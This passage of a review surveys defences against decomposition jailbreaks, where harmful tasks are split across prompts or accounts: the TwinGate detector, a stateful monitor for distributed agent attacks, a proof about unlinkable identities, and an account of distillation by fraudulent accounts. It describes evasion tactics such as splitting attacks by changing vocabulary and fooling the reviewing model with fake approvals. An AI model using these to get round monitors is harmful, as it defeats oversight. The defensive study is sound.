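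The training has to group questions that seem to have little in common. For example, a question about how a program can search through folders may be harmless or may be one piece of a plan to write ransomware. The training loss is similar to AdvQDet's, but it pulls prompts together only if they are pieces of the same harmful task. It pushes ordinary prompts away from the harmful groups without grouping them with each other. The training also includes a direct statement of each harmful task, which gives the pieces a common point to gather around.

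Sun, Li and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million prompts, including pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks. When tested on tasks it had not trained on, TwinGate blocked at least one piece in 77% of them, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The first block came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically got one or two answers before it. When the detector needed three close matches instead of one, it caught only 51% of the tasks. Of the simulated attacks that adapted to the detector, 18% succeeded.

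Blocking one piece of a task doesn't necessarily stop the attacker, who may manage without that piece or find another way to ask for it. The same three language models split up the tasks for both training and testing, so the 77% figure may not hold for attackers who divide their tasks differently. If TwinGate wrongly refuses an innocent question, it will also refuse anyone who later asks almost the same thing.

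### Collecting evidence from several accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) combines similarity with a separate measure of suspicion. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and attackers who divide a cyberattack among several accounts.

The monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, then puts it into a group of similar requests from any account. To save time, it compares the request with the centre of each group instead of every stored request. If a group's total score passes a set limit, another language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they form an attack. For example, if the limit is 2, five related requests that each score 0.45 would trigger the review because they total 2.25, even though none would look alarming alone. A group of ordinary customers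 with the same question would have low scores and wouldn't trigger it.

Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with records of ordinary coding and web tasks. With 100 ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of ordinary conversations. A standard monitor, which checks each conversation separately, caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten ordinary conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%.

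The improvement is real, but the error rate is high for a large service. In one mix of 272 harmful and 27,200 ordinary conversations, a rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrong refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations. Real services may have a much smaller share of attackers, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. An attack also counted as caught after a single refusal, which doesn't show whether the attacker could have continued.

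The best evidence on repeated jailbreak attempts comes from a two-month exercise in the same research. Six testers with full access to the monitor's scores and groups made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They often reused versions of the same jailbreak after changing names, and the monitor flagged these attempts more often as related text built up in other sessions. It also caught 82% of sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals.

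The testers found ways to weaken the monitor. Changing file names or vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, so Brown and colleagues began comparing each request with a set of related groups. Old, ambiguous requests also stayed in memory and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and kept only the strongest evidence for review. The results support looking for jailbreak variants across accounts, but human testers with inside information may behave differently from an automated search.

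### When the service can't tell who is working together

Suppose three accounts each ask a harmless question, and the three answers together would complete a harmful task. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one attacker. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, no detector that relies only on this information can tell the two cases apart.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this observation in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They found that a detector can still work if the attacker gets only one attempt and the honest customers who ask the same questions have established accounts, because the attacker's new accounts are then a clue. If the attacker can retry and learn from refusals, a detector that rarely refuses honest customers can no longer provide strong protection.

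Their experiments used 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for information an attacker would also need. They allowed each detector to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Each of the ten detectors either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. This test was harder than TwinGate's original one because honest users also asked for potentially dangerous pieces, so recognising such a piece did not show that the person asking was an attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the operator needs other evidence, such as reliable identity checks, or a way to control how people use the answers.

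### What companies say they do

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using answers from its Claude language models to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

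Anthropic says it noticed variations of the same prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at a narrow set of abilities. A legitimate application could also send one template that often, so repetition alone would be weak evidence. Anthropic also used internet addresses, account details and information from other firms to identify the companies behind the accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

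The company says it has built classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools that detect coordinated accounts. It doesn't explain how the fingerprinting works or publish detection and false positive rates, so outsiders can't compare these systems with TwinGate or Brown and colleagues' monitor. A few weeks earlier, Google's threat intelligence group had also reported disrupting attempts to copy models (The Hacker News, 2026).

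These accounts show that companies look for patterns across many requests, but not that any deployed service uses Blacklight-style matching. The evidence for that method still comes from research experiments.
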